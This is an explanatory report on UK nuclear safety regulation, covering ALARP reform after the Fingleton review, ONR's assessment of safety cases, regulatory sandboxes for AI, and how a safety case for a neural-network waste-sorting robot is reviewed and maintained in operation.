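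One of Fingleton's main examples is ONR's objective for the public, a dose of 0.02 mSv a year from a site's normal operation. ONR derived it by treating a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death as broadly acceptable and converting that risk into a dose. The average person in Britain receives more than a hundred times as much from other sources, and one transatlantic flight gives about 0.08 mSv. In principle, inspectors can stop asking for further reductions once a site meets the objective, but Fingleton argues that designers treat it as a target they have to reach.

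Relevant good practice can have the same effect. When Hitachi-GE submitted its boiling water reactor for assessment, some ONR inspectors cited a 30 cm lift limit at Sizewell B as good practice, although the two designs differed fundamentally. One suggested alternative involved a 230 m ramp. ONR eventually accepted the original design, after considerable delay and expense. In another of Fingleton's cases, the same reactor gained costly ventilation filters that reduced emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit.

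These examples show that the process can waste money, but they are weaker evidence of how often it does. Fingleton chose not to cite the supporting evidence for the case studies or the responses to the consultation, partly to encourage people to speak openly, so outsiders cannot easily check them. The review also describes a success under the existing rules, in which the Atomic Weapons Establishment saved about £94 million and nine months on one programme by arguing for more proportionate earthquake protection.

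Fingleton made three recommendations that directly affect ALARP. The government should define which risks are tolerable, and regulators should normally treat those at or below the broadly acceptable level as ALARP. Regulators should rewrite their guidance so that nobody mistakes it for a list of requirements, and leave dutyholders to identify good practice, including practice from other high-hazard industries. New legislation should replace gross disproportion with a test of what is proportionate to the risk.

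The last change has some legal support. In a 2011 Supreme Court case, Lord Mance called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss" on the words of the statute. Fingleton reports that lawyers disagree about whether this remark is binding. Nail (2025) points out in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* that the recommendation matters well beyond the nuclear industry, because the same Act covers other employers.

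Two days after the final report came out, the UK government published *Ways of Working* (2025), a set of principles it had drawn up with industry and regulators. The overarching principle is to consider all the relevant risks together. Nine others support it: three on attitudes, such as being open-minded about how a dutyholder demonstrates ALARP; three on communication, including early engagement; and three on process, including respect for earlier decisions and a route to a second opinion. The document repeatedly raises the question of when "enough evidence is enough", and allows rough estimates in place of detailed analysis where they are adequate. It neither adds nor removes legal requirements.

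The UK government's formal response, *Building our nuclear nation* (March 2026), promised an expert panel on how the nuclear industry applies the tolerability bands, a review of regulators' guidance, and legislation to define "grossly disproportionate". Fingleton had wanted a different test instead. The response also described the existing test backwards, as requiring a precaution provided that its *benefit* is not grossly disproportionate to its *cost*. Read literally, that would excuse an employer from taking a precaution whose benefit far exceeded its cost. The legislation will presumably correct this, but the mistake shows how much will depend on the drafting.

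ONR has mostly agreed with the criticism. In *Response to the Nuclear Task Force Interim Report*, Grant (2025) accepted that dutyholders rarely challenge ONR's decisions and said ONR was looking for ways to make them more confident to do so. She also acknowledged that an independent review of ONR's culture had found a tendency towards perfectionism and risk aversion, alongside expertise and professionalism. But she insisted that independent assessment remained central to ONR's work. Mike Finnerty, ONR's chief executive, later told campaign groups that ONR broadly welcomed the recommendations.

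ONR then set up a policy team to deal with misunderstandings about relevant good practice, as it announced in *Government regulators and industry unite on new efficient regulatory principles* (2026). By October 2026 it had published a policy in which it stressed that good practice is a regulatory concept with no basis in legislation. The government has moved more slowly. In *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, Wangmo (2026) reports the Centre for British Progress's assessment that only 10 of the 47 recommendations had progressed significantly by the end of September. Some of the promised clarifications, including definitions of risk, were more than 90 days late.

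Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex argue in *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (Policy Brief, 2026) that the reforms rest on assumption rather than evidence, play down safety risks and deny that there are trade-offs. The barristers' chambers 39 Essex Chambers raises a narrower concern in *A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026), which asks how far the changes might reduce regulatory independence. The government plans to let ONR consider economic growth, climate and national security, which ONR's present guide largely treats as outside its authority. In *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing*, the chambers expects that risks which would now stop a licence application may be acceptable in future.

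Fingleton's argument is strongest where people know that a risk is small, as with a filter that reduces an already tiny, measured emission. Hazards Forum's *Risk regulation and innovation what needs to change* suggests that one line of justification should be enough for a risk below the agreed threshold. For the sorting robot, it is hard to show that the risk is below the threshold, because the estimate depends on a network whose errors nobody can list. Fingleton also wants dutyholders to use cost-benefit analysis more often, but for this robot that analysis can support either buying the curtain or leaving it out.

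Excessive caution could still do harm. If inspectors demanded a perfect network, 400,000 items might stay in the old building for several more years, at a risk of 1 in 500 each year. Each new precaution could also raise the standard of good practice expected everywhere. Once one licensee had fitted a £400,000 curtain, inspectors might expect one in every sorting cell, even those with no sealed cans to protect.

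The change to the legal test would matter most in close cases like the £400,000 curtain. The present test requires the licensee to buy it to prevent £360,000 of expected harm. Under a test of simple proportion, the licensee could argue that the curtain isn't worth buying. An inspector who disagreed would have to rely on the doubt about the network.

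## Judging the case: the regulator's trials and the ways safety cases fail

The people who write the sorting robot's safety case will have spent months on it, and most will want the robot to start work. They will also have made debatable choices, such as whether to buy the £400,000 light curtain. Other people therefore have to check the case, first inside the licensee's organisation and then, if the risk justifies it, at ONR.

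### Review inside the licensee

LC13 requires each licensee to set up a nuclear safety committee and refer safety matters to it for advice. Every meeting must include at least one member who is independent of the licensee's operations. Under ONR's *Nuclear Safety Advice and Independent Challenge* (2023), inspectors also normally look for an internal regulator, a team that questions decisions affecting safety and can take its concerns to the top of the company.

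ONR counts people as independent if they do not manage the activity, have no stake in it and did not help develop the idea. It also expects them to know enough to challenge the reasoning. A licensee may struggle to find anyone on its staff who meets both conditions, because the few employees who understand neural networks probably helped choose the one in the robot. It could bring in a specialist from another industry, which ONR accepts as a way of getting a wider view, but that person may not know how a shielded cell works. The licensee may need two reviewers who work together, one who understands neural networks and one who understands the cell.

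A committee can meet its legal requirements without being much use. ONR warns inspectors that checking how a licensee carries out its LC13 arrangements will not necessarily show whether the committee is effective.

### How ONR samples a case

ONR's inspectors seldom read a whole safety case. *Guidance on Mechanics of Assessment* (Dallas, 2022) tells them to review the main claims broadly and then concentrate on what is most significant, novel or uncertain. For the sorting robot, that would be the network and the equipment that limits the harm from its errors.

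An inspector should work out what the case ought to contain before reading much of it. The most serious shortcomings are often omissions, and a reader who only follows the author's argument sees only what the author thought of. An inspector who had already asked how a battery could reach the press would notice if the fault schedule had no row for it.

Dallas also recommends "deep thin slice" sampling, in which the inspector follows a narrow subject down to the evidence. Suppose the licensee claims that its battery detector misses no more than one battery in 1,000, and cites a test in which it found 3,000 out of 3,000. The inspector asks where the batteries came from and learns that the testers photographed 150 batteries 20 times each. If repeated photographs of the same battery count as one trial, the test supports only a claim that the detector misses no more than about 1 in 50. The inspector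 would then ask whether the licensee had counted the arm's 30,000 picks in the same way, because Dallas considers a weakness found by sampling most unlikely to be isolated.

Inspectors are also wary of spoken assurances. If the vendor's engineer says in a meeting that the network has never confused a valve with a can, the inspector should ask for the records, because the point is central to the case. On a minor factual matter, the inspector may accept a spoken assurance from someone competent and authorised to give one, and should record that person's name.

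The documents may also not match the actual plant. For example, a technician may have moved the light curtain 100 mm closer to the cans to make room for a cable. Inspectors should therefore check some claims against the plant, and Dallas considers three or four samples enough for most inspections. If one claim in ten were wrong, a random sample of four would miss every error about two times in three. Inspectors choose samples better than random selection would, and take more when they find a problem, but ONR's review still cannot replace the licensee's own checking.

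ONR rates the submission green, amber or red. Green means it generally meets relevant good practice, with only minor shortfalls. Amber means there is a significant shortfall, and ONR should consider withholding permission. Red means there is a major shortfall, and ONR should withhold permission. The rating applies to the case as the licensee formally submitted it, so a licensee cannot get a green rating by letting inspectors find its mistakes and then correcting them.

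### Hold points and permission

A hold point is a stage in the work that the licensee may not pass without ONR's permission. Under ONR's *Nuclear Safety Permissioning* (2023), inspectors can set one using powers in the licence conditions, in which case a licensee that disobeys commits an offence. More often, they use powers that the licensee's own procedures give ONR. These powers have no statutory force, but they are more flexible, and ONR can still use the licence conditions if they fail.

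For the sorting robot, the licensee might propose these stages:

1. Install the arm and test it on harmless items, with no sealed cans in the cell.
2. Sort real waste, with an operator approving every pick.
3. Let the arm move without approval.

ONR might set hold points before stages 2 and 3. The one before stage 3 would be more useful, because by then the licensee would have records of how often the operator rejected the network's proposals. ONR typically advises licensees to allow three months for a decision, though a novel or incomplete case can take longer.

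ONR may never assess the robot. Licensees categorise changes by safety significance, and ONR usually lets them make the least significant ones under their own arrangements. ONR can also receive a case "for information only", which means the licensee may proceed. A licensee that described the network as a software update to an existing arm might give the change too low a category. ONR tells inspectors to watch for this, and for projects split into several minor changes that together would deserve a higher category.

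For an exceptionally contentious decision, the senior inspector responsible can ask at least two colleagues whether they support it. They must answer in writing without consulting each other. ONR reserves this step mainly for decisions that could raise risk temporarily to reduce it later, or that are likely to attract outside scrutiny. A decision about the first robot to sort hazardous waste without human approval could fit either description.

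### The 2023 trial of a robotic glovebox

No public decision yet shows how ONR would judge such a robot, but ONR has rehearsed parts of the process in a regulatory sandbox, where regulators and companies work through a realistic proposal together before anyone applies for permission. ONR and the Environment Agency ran the nuclear industry's first sandbox and reported the results in 2023. It covered AI that helps engineers judge the condition of ageing plant and AI that controls a robot in a confined space.

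The second subject began as software for optimising a robot's movements. The participants found this too vague and too easy, so they chose a glovebox in which robotic arms process highly radioactive material. They considered two ways of operating it. In one, a person steers the arms and the AI pushes back through the controls to prevent collisions. In the other, the AI does the job while a person supervises from elsewhere.

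Adelard wrote the outline of a mock case to give them something to argue about. Its main claim was that the system is acceptably safe, secure and environmentally sound, and these claims supported it:

- The requirements are sufficiently defined.
- The system meets them at the start.
- The system will go on meeting them.
- A system that meets them is acceptable.

The fourth claim is easy to overlook, and it fails if somebody has left out an important requirement.

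The participants then discussed four topics in a workshop. On the first, they firmly concluded that nobody could yet put a reliability figure on an AI component, and they feared that trying would encourage bad decisions. Where a failure could have significant consequences, they recommended assuming that the component's probability of failure is 1.

This would undermine part of the sorting robot's case. The estimate of one release in 50,000 years, with a limiter that fails once in 1,000 demands and containment that fails once in 100, assumed only two hazardous movements a year. If all 20,000 picks were hazardous, the same equipment would allow

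20,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.2 releases a year

or one every five years. A licensee that followed the advice literally would have to build a steel wall or take the cans out of the cell.

The advice to assume that the network always fails seems too strict for a modest reliability claim backed by a fair trial. A network that has safely completed 30,000 representative picks does not fail every time, and the published findings give no statistical argument against counting those picks as evidence. The participants cited failed attempts to give AI a safety integrity level, a standard grade of reliability for safety equipment. That is a more ambitious goal than supporting a modest claim. They also thought that long industrial experience with a robot might support a low reliability claim. Assuming failure is still a good way to test the safety case, because it shows how much of the safety depends on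 the network.

They suggested that the whole system could include software without AI to check each of the arm's movements individually. They also suggested judging the quality of what comes out of the glovebox instead of justifying the process that made it. That could work for a product that somebody can inspect before using it, but it would not help with a broken can.

The participants suspected there was no established good practice for inspecting, maintaining and testing AI on a working plant. Tests at the supplier's factory might prove little if the lighting or temperature on site was different. The participants recommended locking the algorithm after training, because a robot that kept learning might not fit ONR's guidance on modifications (LC22) or operating instructions (LC24). Each time it learned something, it would arguably have been modified. The workshop notes also list more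 basic open questions, such as whether a safe state exists and whether there would be a way to dispose of the contaminated robot.

### Weld radiographs and waste, 2025–26

The second project ran for seven months, to March 2026, and involved more than 20 people from ten organisations. ONR and its partners again used a mock case, with claims about the requirements and the system's initial and future performance. This time the companies brought applications they were already considering. All the applications used models that perform a single task, learn from labelled examples and do not change after training.

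Rolls-Royce Submarines and the company building Hinkley Point C wanted AI to examine weld radiographs (X-ray or gamma-ray images that show flaws inside the metal). One model would separate clear films from those with defects, and a second would decide which defects needed action. A radiographer would review every film with an actionable defect but only a sample of the cleared ones.

The target was to detect 90% of actionable defects with 95% confidence, which is the current industry standard. A model could meet it by finding 29 defects out of 29, or 45 out of 46. A model that meets the target could still miss one defect in ten. Suppose 20 films in a batch of 1,000 show actionable defects and the model misses two. If the radiographer rechecks 5% of the cleared films, the chance of finding at least one of the two is about 10%. A human inspector who met the same standard could also miss two,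 so the model may be no worse on average. But a second radiographer might spot what the first overlooked, whereas running the same fixed model again would normally give the same answer.

The developers trained and tested the models only on images of defects. Such a test can show how many defects the models miss, but not how often they flag a sound weld as defective. False alarms matter less for safety than for the estimated saving of about £20 million on a typical new power station project, because each one takes up a radiographer's time.

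Sellafield Ltd and Nuclear Restoration Services brought the waste applications. In one, a model would estimate how runny a sludge is from video of falling drops and recommend how full an operator should make a storage skip. In the other, which is much closer to the example robot, a model would identify particular items in mixed waste, replacing operators' visual checks, so that the site could separate intermediate-level from low-level waste.

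The existing manual process, which combines careful inspection with gamma measurements, had sent no items to the wrong place. The model detected about 80% of the items it was supposed to find. The companies wanted to sort faster without losing accuracy. As a second check, they planned to use a gamma detector with no AI to verify the radioactivity of the items the model had identified.

If the detector measures only the items the model picks out, that check will catch wrong identifications but won't make up for the missing 20%, because it never measures the items the model overlooked. Suppose the waste contains 100 items the model should find, and it finds 80. The other 20 would carry on with the rest of the waste. If the detector also measured everything else, and missed one item in 100, it would let through an average of 0.2 of those 20. ONR describes the check as covering the identified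 items and does not say whether anything measures the others.

When a gamma detector independently checks the items the model flags, engineers should also set the model to flag anything doubtful. It will usually find more of the target items this way. It will also raise more false alarms, but each one leads only to an extra measurement.

The people's record of no errors is also uncertain, because ONR doesn't say how many items it covers. No errors in 300 items would show only that the error rate was probably below 1%. The comparison still favours the people, since a model that overlooks one item in five would have to improve a lot before it could replace their inspection.

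### What "no fundamental reasons" supports

ONR reported that the project had found "no fundamental reasons" why the proposed approaches would be incompatible with the existing regulatory framework. This supports the view that a licensee can put forward a case without new legislation or special rules for AI, which is useful to a company deciding whether to spend money on development.

ONR's finding does not mean that any of the applications would pass. ONR based it on limited information from discussions, and said that safety would depend on the detailed design and how each company carried it out. The report is not a formal regulatory position, and a separate team will make any later decision. The finding also covers only fixed models with a single task. The example robot's network is fixed, but it classifies items and chooses where to grip them and set them down, and an arm then acts on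 its outputs.

When ONR announced the results, it went further than the report and said the project had demonstrated that companies could pursue a wider range of AI uses "safely within the existing regulatory framework". Workshops can show that regulators would be willing to consider a use, but somebody would have to build and test the system to show that it was safe.

ONR's report also summarises an April 2026 research report it had commissioned, which is much less encouraging. Researchers have so far found no suitable way to assure safety and security where an AI failure would have significant consequences. This is compatible with the sandbox's findings, because the sandbox tested whether the framework could accommodate AI as part of a larger system, while the research examined what can be shown about the AI itself. In some sandbox applications, the model was not very important to the overall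 operation, and other steps partly made up for its failures. The research also found many possible uses for AI alongside conventional technology, and ONR now sees signs that good system design could make some of them demonstrably safe.

### The Nimrod safety case

A safety case can go through every stage of review and still be bad. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a recent safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led an independent review published in 2009, found that the case was full of errors and had missed the main dangers, and he called it "virtually worthless as a safety tool".

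In a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that outsourcing the Nimrod safety case in 2004–05 had produced a great deal of paper declaring the aircraft safe. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* quotes the Nimrod review's explanation that those involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They treated the case as a form to fill in, and so lost the best opportunity to prevent the accident.

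Thirty years of flying is evidence of the same kind as 30,000 clean picks. It gives a rough idea of how often the aircraft crashes in familiar conditions, but it cannot rule out a dangerous fault that a search would find. After a successful trial in the mock-up, a licensee could make the same mistake and treat the hazard analysis as a formality because the robot obviously works.

ONR's *Safety cases*, its June 2026 guide for inspectors, reproduces Haddon-Cave's list of common failings in safety cases. Authors gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and auditors checked the process but not the content. Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft wrote at great length, with little help from the people who flew and maintained it. Operators at RAF Kinloss did not know that the original Nimrod safety case existed, and only one computer terminal, at a contractor's site,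 gave full access to it.

Haddon-Cave also endorsed a list of traps by Tim Kelly of the University of York. One is the "apologetic" case, which explains away a known defect because redesign would cost too much. Another is relying on elaborate diagrams of claims and evidence, which make an argument look sound whether or not it is. The sorting robot's safety case could fall into both. The licensee may have bought the arm before anyone discovers that the gripper cannot hold a wet valve, and may then excuse the defect. A diagram can also show a photograph test and a steel wall in identical boxes, as if they gave equal assurance.

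ONR's guide now expects licensees to be open about any use of AI in preparing a safety case, including drafting the text. They must also make sure that the material is fit for purpose. A language model can produce several hundred fluent pages with little effort, so it could easily worsen the first failing on Haddon-Cave's list, excessive length. Licensees would do better to use the model to generate objections to the safety case.

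### Leveson's criticism and the replies

Haddon-Cave wanted to improve safety cases and rename them "risk cases", to remind people that they exist to manage risk rather than assume safety. Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, doubts the approach itself. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists confirmation bias among her main objections. Someone writing a safety case starts from the conclusion that the plant is safe, then looks for evidence to support it.

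With the sorting robot, this could happen without dishonesty. If a manager asks an engineer to show that the limiter stops hazardous movements, the engineer will probably stage a few ordinary collisions and record that the limiter stopped them all. If the manager instead asks the engineer to defeat the limiter, the engineer may put the longest pipe in the gripper and find the 5% gap within an hour.

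Leveson also worries that a regulator who reads a persuasive case will adopt its author's way of thinking. When Andrew Rae repeated this point on a specialists' mailing list, Peter Ladkin asked in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014) why the engineers who certify civil aircraft did not suffer badly from the same bias. Another contributor to the list reported in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* seeing no systematic difference between assessors in the two systems. Some companies submitted the same arguments about the same equipment to both.

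These replies make it less likely that safety cases are unusually prone to bias, but they rest on personal experience, and both systems could be biased. Civil aviation has also looked less reassuring as a comparison since the Boeing 737 MAX accidents. Hobbs (2015) is more pessimistic in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reporting research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to produce a case free of the bias.

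In a 2020 paper, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins accepted that confirmation bias was a credible concern. They rejected some other criticisms because they rested on false premises, such as the idea that engineers only write safety cases at the end of development. Hawkins also helped write AMLAS and SACE, two methods for producing safety cases, so the concession about confirmation bias carries some weight.

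ONR's assessment method addresses part of Leveson's criticism. An inspector who decides what a case should contain before reading it is less likely to accept the author's view of the problem. The sandboxes make accepting that view more likely, because regulators spend days helping companies work out how a case might succeed. Giving the later decision to a separate team reduces this risk, provided its members don't treat the sandbox report as settled.

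### Whether safety cases improve safety

Hardly anyone has measured whether safety cases prevent accidents. Habli and colleagues point out that people adopt most safety activities without knowing whether they work or are worth the cost. This is a fair objection to singling out safety cases, but it gives no reason to trust them.

The research on confidence in safety arguments has a similar weakness. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* examines methods for calculating how much confidence an argument deserves, and finds little evidence that any of them would give trustworthy results in practice. Their inventors usually presented an example with a plausible answer rather than running controlled experiments or testing the method on past cases. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) adds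 that researchers knew little even about what safety experts thought of the benefits of assurance cases.

Accident records are unlikely to show whether safety cases make nuclear sites safer. If 30 sites each had a serious accident once in 1,000 years, together they would have 0.03 accidents a year. If they all then adopted a new kind of safety case, it would take 100 years without an accident to show, at 95% confidence, that the rate had fallen at all. Even then, the improvement might have come from better equipment. Nimrod is one well-documented failure, and it cannot show how many accidents other safety cases prevented.

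It would be easier to measure whether reviewers find mistakes. The licensee could plant ten errors in a draft of the robot's case, such as a wrong stopping distance or a missing row in the fault schedule, and give it to reviewers without telling them what the errors were. If the reviewers found only six, the licensee could reasonably suspect that they had also missed a good share of the real errors. Real errors, particularly omissions, might be harder to spot than planted ones, so a good score would be weaker evidence than a bad one.

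### Eight questions for the sorting robot

A reviewer with limited time could ask the licensee these questions. Any answer in the right-hand column should stop approval until somebody has dealt with it, however strong the rest of the case is.

| Question | Answer that should stop approval |
|---|---|
| What waste will arrive, and what else is in the cell? | The licensee does not know, or the cell differs from the description in a way that affects safety. |
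| How did you look for ways the robot could cause harm? | The team listed the network's known errors and went no further. |
| What protects the cans if the network gives the worst possible command? | "It would never do that", or a monitor that relies on the same camera. |
| What share of hazardous movements can the limiter recognise? | The licensee can give only the failure rate of the limiter's parts. |
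| What finds a battery that the network has missed? | Nothing, or a check that examines only the items the network has flagged as batteries. |
| What did you test, and is that network the one in the cell? | The developers trained it on the test items, the trial was too small for the claim, or somebody has since retrained the network. |
| Why not use remote control? | The licensee compared the robot only with sorting by hand. |
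| Who tried to prove the case wrong, and what did you change as a result? | Nobody independent tried, or the operators have never seen the case. |

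## Keeping the case valid after the robot starts work

Reviewers approve the sorting robot with one version of its network, one set of hardware and one kind of waste. It may then work for twenty years, and any of these could change in that time. The licensee has to notice when something the safety case relied on is no longer true, and work out how much of the evidence still applies.

### The conditions that apply during operation

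Six licence conditions matter most for keeping the case valid. ONR's *Latest publications* still lists the February 2017 licence condition handbook, and ONR's current guides for inspectors quote the same requirements.

| Condition | What the licensee must do | Use for the sorting robot |
|---|---|---|
| LC7, incidents | Notify, record, investigate and report them | Investigate each hazardous movement |
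| LC15, periodic review | Review and reassess safety cases systematically | Compare the current waste with the waste in the case |
| LC21, commissioning | Have a qualified person witness and assess the tests, and keep full records | Run the early trials |
| LC22, modification | Classify, justify and control changes | Control retraining and new software |
| LC23, operating rules | Stay within the limits the safety case sets | Accept waste only from the named building |
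| LC28, maintenance and testing | Inspect and test plant at the intervals in a written schedule | Test the brakes, lamps, camera and network |

LC7 covers incidents that another condition or ONR specifies, and any others the licensee considers necessary. The licensee should therefore decide in advance that a battery found on its way to the press counts as an incident, even if nothing catches fire. Under LC23 and LC28, a supervisor who sees a sign that safety may be affected must tell the licensee at once, and the licensee must then act and investigate under LC7.

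LC15 sets no fixed interval for reviews, but UK sites usually carry out a full one about every ten years. In that time, a vendor releasing two versions a year would release twenty networks. The regular tests under LC28 are more useful for catching a change early. ONR's *LC 28*, a guide for inspectors, treats a missed test interval as a breach of the licence condition and a change to an interval as a modification. Where a licensee monitors the condition of its plant, ONR also wants the licensee to be clear about what it measures, what result is acceptable and whether the measurements cover every way the plant could fail.

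Engineers could test the robot every week in two parts. They first give the network 500 stored photographs. Its weights are frozen, so a different answer from last week's suggests that somebody has changed the software or the computer is faulty. They then put 50 reference objects on the tray. If the network still reads the stored photographs correctly but misreads the objects, the likely cause is a lamp, the lens or the camera. If both parts give the usual results but errors on real waste are rising, the waste has probably changed.

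### Why "modification" is an awkward fit

*LC22*, ONR's April 2026 guide for inspectors, says the licence's broad definition of a modification includes changes to safety-related software, operators' workarounds and the planned defeat of an interlock. Retraining the network is clearly a modification, and operators who habitually restart the arm without looking may also have made one.

The LC22 process begins when somebody proposes a change, but batteries could gradually become more common in the waste without anyone altering the plant or proposing anything. The licensee would find out only if it was measuring the waste or the robot's errors.

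ONR's approach to classifying modifications suits learned components better. Inspectors check that the licensee has classified a change by the harm it could cause if badly designed or carried out, assuming that no safety system works. A change that could cause a significant hazard off the site, such as a dose above 5 mSv, belongs in the top category. If the significant hazard would be only on the site, the change belongs in the second category, and the licensee should inform ONR. The robot's possible accidents could give a worker 30 to 40 mSv, so any retraining probably belongs in the second category, even if the vendor added only a few pictures. ONR may allow limited credit for a proven safety system that the change clearly doesn't affect. A steel wall around the cans could qualify for that credit, but it would not protect against battery accidents.

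Justifying the change is harder than classifying it, because retraining can alter any of the network's answers. The evidence that lapses depends on the kind of change:

| Change | Example | Evidence that lapses | Evidence that usually stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed inputs | More batteries, or a new kind of item | Error rates for the whole waste stream | The network's results on familiar items |
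| Worn hardware | Weak brakes or a dim lamp | Stopping distances, or tests that relied on clear images | Proofs about the decision program |
| Supplier update outside the network | New camera or motion software | Tests of the new part and of everything that uses its output | Strength of walls and covers |
| Retraining | 200 extra pictures of crushed batteries | All tests of the network | Barriers that hold for any command |
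| Continuous learning | The network adjusts itself after each pick | All tests of the network, each time it learns | Barriers that hold for any command |

Even slight hardware wear can matter. If wear reduces the braking from 5 m/s² to 4 m/s², an arm moving at 1 m/s needs 225 mm to stop instead of 200 mm, so a light curtain set exactly 200 mm from the cans no longer protects them.

Retraining the network can also undermine the case for the limiter, even if the limiter itself is unchanged. The estimate that the limiter misses 5% of hazardous movements depends on which hazardous movements the network tends to cause. If a new version grips long pipes further from the middle, the limiter could miss 20%, and releases would become about four times as frequent.

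A licensee that wanted continuous learning would have to show that every change the network might make to itself was safe. Adelard thinks this is probably infeasible in most cases and would limit such networks to uses where the system can tolerate anything they do.

### Failures outside the nuclear industry

ONR knows of only limited examples of AI in operational use, so nuclear sites have little experience with it. Some cases from vehicles and weapons are better documented.

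A clear example of drift involved conventional software. In February 1991 a Patriot missile battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. The US General Accounting Office found that the battery's computer had been running for more than 100 hours. Over that time, a rounding error in its timekeeping had grown to about a third of a second, so the system looked for the missile in the wrong place. The designers had expected the battery to run for only a few hours at a time. A few days earlier, the Patriot project office had warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. A rule to restart the computer every eight hours would have been more useful.

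In October 2021, Tesla sent new driver-assistance software to cars in a test programme. After the update, a communication fault between two chips disturbed the neural networks that processed video, and some cars gave false collision warnings or braked unexpectedly. Tesla withdrew the update within about a day and recalled 11,704 cars. The incident is a good reason to retest a neural network after an update to the software around it.

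In December 2023, two Waymo driverless cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck a few minutes apart. A tow truck was pulling the pickup at an odd angle, and the cars' software wrongly predicted where the pickup would go. Machines that run the same neural network share its errors, so a licensee with five identical sorting cells should consider stopping all five when one makes a hazardous movement.

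### Deciding how much to test again

Adelard expects any change to the training data or the training process to require complete revalidation of the network. ONR's sandbox report is less strict, saying that not every change needs complete revalidation and that licensees should define a proportionate way of assessing the impact. The two positions are compatible if the licensee records what each claim in the safety case depends on. When something changes, the licensee can then treat every claim that depends on it as lapsed until it has new evidence or narrows the claim, and leave the other claims in place.

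Suppose a new kind of item makes up 5% of the waste, or 1,000 items a year, and the network has not been retrained. The old trial still supports a limit of 1 hazardous movement in 10,000 for the other 19,000 items, or 1.9 a year. If the robot picks 3,000 of the new items without a hazardous movement, the limit for those is 1 in 1,000, or one a year, which brings the total to 2.9 a year. With the £400,000 light curtain in place, releases would stay far below the quota of one in 500 years, so 3,000 extra picks would be enough, whereas retraining would require 30,000. The new items must be tested among ordinary waste, because an unfamiliar object may also change the network's output for the items beside it.

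After retraining, engineers can find new mistakes quickly by running the old and new networks on the same 30,000 photographs and examining only the answers that differ. This can't replace a fresh trial, because it misses errors that both networks make and the vendor may have used some of the photographs for training.

None of this works unless the licensee controls updates. ONR wants supply contracts to provide for secure and traceable updates. The sorting robot should therefore not update automatically, and it should not start if the fingerprint of its weights file doesn't match the approved one.

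Adelard warns that keeping the safety case for such a robot up to date may take much more work than for conventional plant, and may be feasible only where few changes are likely. Developers can reduce the work by training the robot's network on a wider range of waste than the cell now receives. The network may then be slightly less accurate on current waste, but it should perform better when the waste changes. The loss of accuracy is probably worth accepting for a robot clearing an old building whose contents are uncertain.

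### A staged start and rules for stopping

ONR's advice to begin with strict controls and relax them as experience grows could lead to stages like these:

| Stage | Limits | Results needed to move on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless waste, dummy cans | 30,000 picks with no hazardous movement |
| 2 | Real waste, dummy cans, operator approves every pick | 3,000 proposals, none hazardous |
| 3 | Real waste, dummy cans, no approval | 10,000 picks with no hazardous movement |
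| 4 | Real cans, limits set by the full safety case | Continued monitoring |

At the normal rate of 80 picks a day, stage 2 would take about eight weeks and stage 3 about six months. In stage 2, a second person should review recordings of the proposals, since the operator may approve a bad one without noticing.

Stage 3 still uses dummy cans because 3,000 proposals without a hazardous movement show only that such movements are probably rarer than 1 in 1,000, or 20 a year. Without the light curtain, that rate could lead to 0.01 releases a year from real cans, five times the quota. By the end of stage 3, the 13,000 picks of real waste support an upper limit of about 1 in 4,300. The licensee still needs the stage 1 trial to reach 1 in 10,000, but it now has some evidence that the harmless waste was a fair substitute for real waste.

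ONR expects commissioning to stay within the approved safety case and the licensee to resolve any issues before the next stage. The licensee should therefore include all four stages in the original case, along with the results needed for each. If it waits until stage 2 to decide what counts as success, people keen to move on will be setting the standard. The licensee should also relax one limit at a time. If the arm gets faster in the same week as approvals end, it will be hard to tell which change caused a new problem.

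The robot also needs rules for when to stop:

- **A hazardous movement:** stop after every one until somebody has found the cause. Waiting for statistics would take too long, because a robot that really averaged two a year would still make five or more in about one year in twenty.
- **Batteries found before the press:** stop at four in a month. If the network misses ten a year, chance alone would cause this about once in eight years. If batteries rose to one item in ten, the rule would stop the robot within a month about 97% of the time.
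- **The weekly test:** stop if any stored photograph gets a new answer, or if the network misreads two reference objects it used to read correctly.
- **Stopping distance:** stop if it exceeds the distance assumed in the safety case.

After a stop, the robot can restart at stage 2 and work its way back up.

### A new container in the second year

In the robot's second year, staff at the building that sends the waste run out of plastic bags and start packing small scrap in round steel tins with lids. Four tins a day reach the cell. Operators see them on the first morning but don't report them, because they are dry metal items under 5 kg, which the safety case allows. The network classes them as scrap metal, and the arm puts them in the container for the press.

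On the fourteenth working day, the battery detector finds its fourth battery of the month, three of which were inside tins. The supervisor stops the robot, locks the press and tells the licensee, which opens an investigation under LC7. The weekly test gives its usual results, so the engineers suspect the waste is the cause. The press runs only once a month, and everything sorted since the tins arrived is still on the site. Operators open the containers by remote control and find five more batteries in tins that the detector had passed.

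| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The barriers protect the sealed cans | Stands: the tins are within the weight and size limits |
| The network makes at most 1 hazardous movement in 10,000 picks | Lapses for trays with tins on them, because the trial had none |
| The network finds 95% of batteries | Lapses: the camera can't see into a closed tin |
| The detector misses at most 1 battery in 1,000 | Lapses for batteries in tins: it missed five out of eight |

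The vendor offers to retrain the network to recognise tins. The licensee's design authority turns this down, because a network that has learned to pick up round steel tins might be more likely to grip the round steel lid of a sealed can. The design authority proposes that, before the arm starts, operators lift the tins off the tray by remote control, open them and put the contents back on the tray. This would take 20 minutes a day, for four tins at five minutes each.

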